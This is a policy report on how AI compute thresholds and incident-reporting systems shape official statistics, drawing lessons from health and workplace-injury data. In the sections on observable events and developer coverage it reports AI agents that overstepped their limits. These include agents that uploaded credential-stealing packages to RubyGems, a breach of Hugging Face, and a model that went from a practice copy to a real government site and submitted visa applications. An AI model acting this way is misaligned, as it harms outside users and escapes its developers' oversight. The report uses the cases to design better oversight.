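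The early counts fit the forecast well. It predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's database had 24. By April 2025, outside estimates put about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The forecast's intervals also contained every count for 2020–2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning had fitted the forecast to data from those years.

The bigger problem is that the "observed" counts include outsiders' guesses about secret models. If those guesses are systematically too high, the forecast and the data used to check it will share that error.

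### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports, as McCandlish does, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier.

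The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 may therefore be too high as well. One company's figures aren't enough to tell, since other developers may use more compute.

Because "most" means more than half, a law that applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP covers fewer than half of the Claude models released in 2026. It could cover an even smaller share of their use. Suppose a developer offers ten models, four of them above the threshold, and 80% of customers' conversations are with the six smaller models because they are cheaper. The law covers 40% of the models but only 20% of the conversations. If every conversation were equally likely to cause an incident, the developer would have no duty to report four out of five incidents.

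Catastrophic incidents probably depend more on the strongest models, so coverage of those might be better. Nesov, who revised an estimate for the Opus 4 series in backslashN's thread, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and several Opus models did not. Nesov also guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that techniques developed since then save about two-thirds of the compute. By those guesses, an equally capable model would now need about 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold.

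Kaplan expects the gap to grow. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. A new company that did this would never become a "frontier developer" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, so those laws would not require it to report an incident, however capable its models were.

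Anthropic has a commercial interest in how states regulate its models, but the disclosure doesn't obviously serve that interest. Since June 2026 the company has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more of its models under the law.

### How health statisticians deal with a new definition

Farr's list of causes of death was the first of many, and every revision threatened to break the series. Since 1999 the United States has coded deaths under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which replaced the ninth (ICD-9). The National Center for Health Statistics, the federal office that compiles the figures, took a large sample of deaths from 1996 and coded each one under both systems. For each cause it then calculated a comparability ratio:

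comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means that the change made no net difference. The ratio was about 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia, largely because the new rules more often treated pneumonia as a complication of another disease on the certificate. It was about 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease, because ICD-10 included some dementias that ICD-9 had put under another heading. Both counts came from the same certificates, so the differences were due to classification rather than to any change in what people died of.

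A statistician can multiply the final annual figure in the old series by the ratio and compare the result with the first in the new one.

| Cause | Deaths in 1998 (ICD-9) | Ratio | 1998 adjusted | Deaths in 1999 (ICD-10) | Apparent change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 91,900 | 0.70 | 64,100 | 63,700 | −31% | −1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 22,700 | 1.55 | 35,300 | 44,500 | +96% | +26% |

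The new rules caused almost all of the fall in pneumonia and most of the rise in Alzheimer's disease. Some of the remaining 26% for Alzheimer's may reflect doctors becoming more willing to write the diagnosis on a certificate. The ratio cannot correct for this because it takes the certificates as given.

### Applying the method to compute and incidents

AI regulators could calculate the same kind of ratio when they change a rule. Suppose the European Commission stopped counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Developers would report each model's compute under both rules for a year. If 20 models totalled 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP under the old rule and 4.0 × 10^26 under the new one, the ratio would be 0.8, and a statistician could multiply earlier totals by 0.8 to extend the new series backwards.

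This would work better for totals than for single models. A developer that generated no synthetic data would have a ratio of 1, while another's might be 0.6. The ratio would also be less reliable for earlier years, when developers used less synthetic data. With only a handful of models each year, one unusual training run could noticeably change the ratio.

Raw inputs would solve much of this. American statisticians could recode the deaths of 1996 because the certificates still contained the doctors' descriptions. For compute, the equivalent is a separate record for each stage of training:

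- chip-hours, chip type, number format and utilisation;
- active parameters and training tokens;
- synthetic tokens generated, kept and published;
- attempts generated during reinforcement learning.

An office with these records could recalculate each total under any later rule. If it had stored only a total of 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, it could not tell whether synthetic data made up 2% of that or 25%.

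Incident counts also need a ratio to link figures collected under old and new definitions. If a state changed its definition of a critical safety incident, officials could classify a year's existing reports under both versions, as long as the descriptions were detailed enough. But those reports would not include events outside the old definition, because developers would never have reported them. When a definition becomes wider, officials have to collect reports under the new version for a period, mark which ones would have met the old version, and calculate the ratio from those counts.

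Every published figure should also come with the version of the definition used, including the counting rule, the threshold and the date each took effect. This takes almost no work. Without it, someone who finds a jump in the series ten years later may not be able to tell whether the rules or the models changed.

Comparability ratios correct for changes in a definition, so even a perfect set would not correct for a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP that ages as models change. Measuring that effect directly would require rebuilding a 2024 model with 2026 methods to see how much compute it took. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are a substitute, but they disagree too much for an official series. If efficiency improves threefold a year, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If it improves sixfold a year, the equivalent is 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, four times as much.

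### Fixed, moving or replaced thresholds

A fixed threshold gives the simplest series, since every year's count uses the same cutoff. It works best if the threshold is low. An office that collects reports on every model above 10^25 FLOP can also publish the number above 10^26, but it would have no reports on the smaller models if it had started at 10^26. The workload would grow as more models cross the threshold, perhaps to 165 models by 2028 if the forecast holds.

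Raising the threshold regularly would limit that workload, but it would also make the threshold age faster. If legislators raised it tenfold over two years while efficiency improved 36-fold, a model would need the equivalent of 360 times the original compute to trigger the duty. Lowering the threshold, as Anthropic suggests, would bring efficient models back under the duty, but only for a while. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers would offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months. At threefold a year, they would offset it in about 25 months.

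Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. A rule covering all new models within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the median forecast. Such a steady count would make staffing easier to plan. But it would be useless as an indicator of growth, because the threshold rises with the largest run, and a model could drop out of the count just because a competitor trained a larger one.

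The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run. Suppose that run used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but outsiders believed it used 8 × 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run should be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a regulator that relied on the outside estimate would set it at 8 × 10^25 and miss every model in between. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this error is realistic. Such a threshold would probably work only if all the leading developers had to report their compute.

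Developer size is easier to check than compute, and better algorithms don't directly make it a less reliable test. California already applies some of its duties only to developers above a revenue threshold. Legislators raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). A size test would cover a large company's efficient models along with its biggest ones, but it would miss small companies' models. The law's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that smaller developers' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

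Measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which they can measure before the later and possibly riskier stages of training. Kaplan objects that loss misses everything reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The companies also measure loss on different data, so the losses of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (0.237) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) cannot be compared.

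Kaplan would add an index of the finished model's abilities, and thinks it would be harder to manipulate because developers would have to make the product worse or lie. This may be too optimistic, because scores also depend on how testers set up the model. Anthropic, for example, tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in public configurations. A developer that wanted a low score could choose a weak configuration without changing the product. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could be sure whether it passed a threshold of 155. A developer can't measure the finished model before training it, so the index could not replace compute as a trigger for early notification.

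The best choice for a statistical series is probably to require a report from any company that meets either a low, fixed compute threshold or a company-size test. This would cover both an efficient model from a large developer and a very large training run by a small one. Capability scores would be an extra column in the return.

The threshold is easier to change in some places than in others. Kumar and Manning note that EU officials can raise or lower theirs. In California, legislators removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*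 page set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and wider incident reporting. If legislators extended the reporting duty to all developers, California's incident count would probably rise sharply in the first year. The state could measure how much of the increase came from the new rule by marking which reports the old law would have required.

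## Which reporting designs produce better data?

California officials recommended wider incident reporting in November, but the quality of the data will depend on details that legislators have not settled. Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident they cover, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what the recipient does next. They compared American systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

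Most reporting systems aim either to learn from failures or to hold somebody responsible, rather than both, because people report less when they expect to be fined for what they reveal. Who receives the reports therefore matters a lot, and workplace safety is a good field in which to study this.

### Two ways to count workplace injuries

The United States collects data on workplace injuries through both a statistical office and a regulator. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) conducts a yearly survey of a sample of employers, who are generally required to answer, and uses the answers only for statistics. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers, requires employers to report every work-related death, hospital admission, amputation and loss of an eye. Many workplaces must also send OSHA a yearly summary of their injuries. Workers'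 compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, is another source of records.

| Source | What the recipient does with it | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| BLS survey | Publishes statistics | 20–70% of cases, compared with workers' compensation |
| OSHA severe-injury reports | Inspects and fines | Perhaps 50% or more of severe injuries |
| OSHA yearly summaries | Inspects and fines | 54–65% of the workplaces that owed one in 2016–2018 |
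| Workers' compensation | Pays benefits | About 25% of lost-time injuries in California |

The range for the BLS survey comes from studies cited by Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017) in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*. They add that workers' compensation also misses cases, so the survey probably misses more than the comparison suggests.

Employers reported 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries to OSHA between January 2015 and April 2017, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2018). A former head of OSHA estimated that perhaps half or more of severe injuries went unreported. When states checked employers' reports against compensation records, less than 25% of injuries were missing in one state and about 50% in another, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Injuries and Illness*.

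These figures don't show which recipient gets better data, because the two systems count different injuries. The gap in OSHA's data is more worrying, since an amputation is hard to overlook, while the BLS survey includes many minor injuries that an employer could easily miss.

The BLS survey looks better in comparisons with workers' compensation, though the results vary. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* describes a study that linked individual cases in six states. The survey missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries and workers' compensation missed more than 180,000, including about 69,000 that both missed. If the researchers estimated the 69,000 with the simple capture-recapture formula, there were about 887,000 injuries in all, which would make the survey about 62% complete and workers' compensation about 80%. The two seem to have been much closer in California, where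 workers' compensation was about 75% complete and the survey was at a similar level, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health*.

### Does confidentiality make reports more complete?

BLS promises employers confidentiality, but its survey still undercounts injuries, partly because it relies largely on records that employers keep under OSHA's rules. Confidentiality may make a company more willing to share those records, but an employer who leaves out an injury because an inspector might see the records will leave it out of the survey too.

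There is evidence that people are more willing to report incidents when their reports can't be used against them. In a survey by Harper and Helmreich that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but aviation has used a system with similar protections since 1975. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports, some with information available nowhere else.

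Two million is a measure of willingness. Nobody knows how many events pilots and controllers kept to themselves, so it says little about completeness.

The same design failed on American railroads, where NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting close calls. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved airlines and workers in designing its system from the start, and it also runs other reporting programmes with labour unions. The AI industry has hardly any unions. AI developers also compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models, so a voluntary system for them might well resemble the railway one.

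### A statistical office, a regulator or both?

Regulators are the natural recipients for reports of serious incidents because they can demand missing records, inspect logs and punish false reports. But their powers also give developers a reason to hesitate before reporting. The Governor of California has announced proposals that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. An engineer might be more reluctant to report a borderline event if the report could take the company's main product offline.

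Wei and Heim note that a regulator may not seek out incident reports if it expects them to damage its reputation. Agencies without regulatory powers are less exposed to this pressure.

A developer reporting compute to a statistical office would have no reason to keep its total below a threshold, because the office could not use the figures to impose a duty. A serious drawback is that if the office learned of a dangerous failure, its confidentiality rule might stop it from telling the people who could act. This is probably tolerable for compute reporting, but much harder to defend for an ongoing incident, such as an AI agent breaking into hospital computer systems.

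Under a split design, developers would report serious incidents to the regulator, and near misses and detailed compute records to a body that cannot punish them. Similarly, airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, while NASA receives reports of lesser events. For near misses, an agency like NASA would be more useful than a statistical office because it could issue warnings without naming the source.

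However, a split system could let a developer hide an embarrassing incident by sending it only to the protected body and claiming to have reported it. The law would have to state that a protected report never replaces a compulsory one. With that rule, a split seems the best of these arrangements for data quality. But the United States has no obvious equivalent of NASA for AI, and developers would have to trust whichever agency took the role.

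### When a total gives a company away

With perhaps a dozen large developers, a published total can reveal one company's figure even if the table names nobody. Suppose three companies report how much training compute they used in a year, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Company | Training compute |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 4 |
| **Published total** | **94** |

In this example, a table that is meant to be anonymous gives the total compute used by companies A, B and C as 94. B can subtract its own 30 and learn that A and C used 64 between them. B then knows that A, its main competitor, used at most 64, which is only 7% above A's actual figure.

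Statistical offices commonly withhold a total that covers fewer than three companies. That rule would not help here, so many also use a "p-percent" rule. They take the total, subtract the two largest companies, and withhold the figure if the remainder is less than a set percentage of the largest. With the percentage set at 10%:

94 − 60 − 30 = 4, which is less than 10% of 60, so the office withholds the total

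If C had used 20 units, the remainder would be 20 and the office could publish the new total of 110. B could then conclude only that A had used at most 80 units, a third more than the 60 it actually used.

An office that withholds one figure often has to withhold a second to protect it. If the office published totals for all twelve developers and for the remaining nine, anyone could recover the missing 94 by subtraction. With only twelve companies, a table divided by country, year and type of training would soon be mostly blank.

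Incident counts are even harder to publish without identifying companies, because journalists have already named the companies in many cases. If a state's summary mentioned one cyberattack on a platform for sharing models, most readers would know whose agents were responsible. An office could combine several years, publish ranges instead of exact figures, or ask companies for permission to publish, but each option would delay the series or make it less precise.

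The small number of AI developers is an argument for publishing incident reports under the company's name after a delay, as American regulators do for car crashes and medical devices. Outsiders could then compare the reports with independent lists of incidents and estimate how many went unreported. Some companies would probably write less candidly if competitors and lawyers could read their reports, so named publication suits basic facts better than frank accounts of who made a mistake.

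### Observable events or judgements about risk

Companies report less when definitions are vague. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety when American safety officials had not made clear which documents about defects they wanted. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the fault in question. Kesari found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% when states closed the loophole for encrypted data in their data-breach rules. Complaints measure harm rather than reporting, but the drop suggests that the wording had mattered.

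The AI Act's definition has a similar weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to models. "Serious harm to property" appears to refer to physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count without the Commission's broader guidance. In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a software registry, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, although it did report the Hugging Face breach. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

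For California, LawAI would replace judgements about catastrophic risk with events that an engineer can observe. A developer would have to report each of these even if nobody was hurt:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or theft;
- a model getting around its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously;
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it.

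Under this list, two companies with the same incident would be more likely to reach the same answer, which would make their figures more comparable. They would still need to use some judgement. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The model had plainly gone outside its task, but it got around a control only if someone had tried to stop it from reaching the live site.

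LawAI also proposes letting Cal OES add categories by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. The law could then cover new kinds of failure sooner, but Cal OES would need to mark each addition in its figures as another change of definition.

### Should near misses count?

Serious harm is rare, so a count limited to it contains little information. A rise from two harmful incidents to three in a year could easily be chance. A rise from 200 near misses to 300 is very unlikely to be, as long as the events were separate and developers had not changed how they looked for them. In the hospital study in which 82% of incidents harmed nobody, fewer than 1% caused major harm. According to another estimate cited by Wei and Heim, healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

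Experts increasingly want AI developers to report near misses. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes this the first of seven recommendations in its September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. LawAI would also require developers to report near misses, along with any other event they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This last category would capture worrying events that no list had anticipated. But the number reported would depend on how cautious each developer was, so the office collecting the reports should count these events separately from the observable ones.

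At 300 near misses for each harmful event, a year with ten harmful incidents could produce 3,000 near misses, more than a small office could investigate. AI agents might produce far more, since a coding agent may try several forbidden commands in an afternoon. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, identifies how California sorts incoming incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape its system for years. A sensible compromise would be to require individual reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm, and monthly counts by category for the others. The developer would also have to report how many agent tasks or hours each count covered.

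Near-miss counts are easy to misread because they depend heavily on how closely each developer monitors its systems. Harmful incidents have victims who may complain, but the developer may be the only one who knows about a near miss. The company that reports the most near misses may simply have the best logs, and punishing it for the total would encourage its competitors to monitor less closely. According to Wei and Heim, safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them.

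### The developer or the model

The three state laws require reports only about models above the compute threshold. LawAI proposes using the threshold to decide which companies are covered, and requiring those companies to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including unreleased ones and ones still in training. Outsiders cannot confirm from public information whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above 10^26 FLOP, but under LawAI's proposal the reporting requirement would not depend on that.

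GovAI likewise wants the reporting duty to include training, evaluation and internal use. Some earlier proposals were narrower. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, covers only incidents after deployment. Many of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so a system limited to deployed models could have missed them.

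Attaching the reporting duty to developers rather than to individual models would still miss incidents that involve no large developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. They add that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. When a model runs on someone's own computer, its developer has no logs to search and may never hear of an incident.

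Only reports from other people could fill that gap. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and other organisations, and reports from the public. American pesticide reporting works somewhat like this, drawing on farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and state governments. Extra sources also improve existing reports. In the FAA's data on collisions with wildlife, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the total and added information to another 7%.

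Collecting reports from more sources brings in more duplicates and more complaints unrelated to safety. An office would need staff to match reports of the same event and give that event a single ID number. Matched records from two independent sources could also be used for capture-recapture, which estimates how many events went unreported.

### A quick notice, then a full report

A developer cannot know the cause of a complicated failure within 72 hours, but delaying the report until the cause is certain can leave victims exposed. Wei and Heim suggest that a phased duty may suit severe AI incidents, with the developer filing a short first notice and amending it as the investigation proceeds. The European Code of Practice already uses this approach, but SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to require a technical investigation or a second report.

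First incident notices will often be wrong, so an office should keep both the original and corrected versions and publish how much they differ. If developers filed 40 first notices in a year and later changed the severity rating in ten, readers of the next year's provisional figures would know that about a quarter of the ratings might change. The office couldn't calculate that share if it had overwritten the original notices.

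Incident reports should use the same core fields. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend collecting a standard set of information for all AI incidents, adding details for particular sectors such as medicine, and automating the collection of technical details where possible. The OECD has developed a common reporting framework, but Wei and Heim warn that getting companies to adopt such standards may be difficult.

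The quality of a later investigation depends on what evidence survives. GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve, and LawAI proposes that they keep evidence of an incident for five years. OSHA's experience supports a long period. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of record-keeping violations OSHA cited had fluctuated. OSHA staff partly attributed this to a 2012 court decision that limited how long the agency had to cite violations. But AI logs may contain private conversations or passwords, and keeping them longer gives thieves more chances to steal them.

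GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution of agents, so that investigators can tell whose agent did something. This would help make incident data more complete too, because a victim that finds an intruder in its systems can report an AI incident only if it knows the intruder was an AI agent.

GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. LawAI would give Cal OES the power to compel records and testimony, direct the developer to answer specific questions, and bring in outside experts to examine the developer's systems. The American model in transport is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. Airlines and manufacturers have some reason to cooperate because they get access to what it learns. An AI board would probably handle only a few cases a year, but those would show how often developers' own accounts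 misidentified the cause.

### Penalties and looking less hard

A fine can make a company file a report it would rather withhold. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million also apply to false and misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods (2025). But if a company thinks the state has a 10% chance of discovering a missing report, the expected fine is at most $100,000. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, and bad publicity might cost the company far more.

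OSHA's yearly summaries show that a legal duty to report does not by itself ensure that most workplaces comply. GAO estimated that 35% of the workplaces required to file a summary for 2016 did so, rising to 42% for 2017 and 46% for 2018. Some 247,000 workplaces still had not filed for 2018. There are only a dozen or so large AI developers, so an official could at least call each one that had not filed.

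Penalties for not reporting an incident don't apply to a company that never noticed it, and might encourage companies not to look. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, cited by Wei and Heim, found that companies may deliberately keep fewer records when they fear that lawyers will use them in court. LawAI sees a similar risk in the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to Cal OES, because a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its models less thoroughly. It therefore wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. An auditor could test those procedures by staging a harmless break-out and checking whether staff report it.

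Employees are another check. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires internal channels for their concerns. Such protection may work less well for people who feel insecure in their jobs. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* used capture-recapture on two sets of injury records and estimated that 22.6% of injuries among insecurely employed workers went unreported, compared with 15% among those with standard jobs. Fear of losing work is one plausible explanation, and it could also deter contractors who test AI models from reporting problems. Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisals persists even when reporting is anonymous.

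### What a safe harbour should protect

A safe harbour shields people from some of the consequences of reporting. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early, candid reports. LawAI suggests a mild version for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat a developer that reported all its incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring it rather than imposing sanctions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends that regulation establishing a reporting system protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part. For a voluntary system, it instead suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

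A broad safe harbour could let a negligent company escape responsibility by reporting an incident first. The company might also report hundreds of trivial events in case one of them later led to a lawsuit, which would inflate the count and make the important reports harder to find. A narrower safe harbour, like the one in the House's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, would reduce both risks by protecting the report but not the conduct behind it. Lawmakers could also withdraw protection from late or misleading reports.

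Accountability can have benefits that a safe harbour would weaken. Kesari found that when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Full immunity might therefore improve the data but make the industry more dangerous. This is another reason to protect reports of near misses much more strongly than reports of incidents that hurt people.

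### The cost of overlapping systems

Business groups have objected to separate state rules from the start. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed California's SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a State Assembly analysis. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that OpenAI and business groups wanted one national policy. Anthropic supported the bill but also would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

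Wei and Heim fear that AI incident reporting will repeat the problems of cybersecurity, where they count at least 45 federal reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. This makes the data hard to combine, and the extra paperwork can discourage people from reporting. A single AI incident in 2027 could require separate reports to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office, and to the White House's task force if its process is ready.

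A leaked report may also show others how to repeat an attack. LawAI wants Cal OES to share reports with other states and the federal government under equivalent confidentiality rules, and to send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness. Other companies could then fix the problem sooner, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. A first alert could describe the weakness without including the full report.

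One shared portal would eliminate much of the duplicate reporting. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency. Dixon and Frase propose a common set of minimum requirements that different agencies could adapt. But a year later, CSET (2025), the research centre that published their work, still found no such framework for AI.

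Governments could share a reporting portal without agreeing on what counts as an incident. The form could collect the facts once, assign the event a single ID number, and record separately whether it met the Californian, New York, Illinois, federal and European definitions. Each office would receive the reports its law required, and statisticians could combine the counts without counting the same event more than once.
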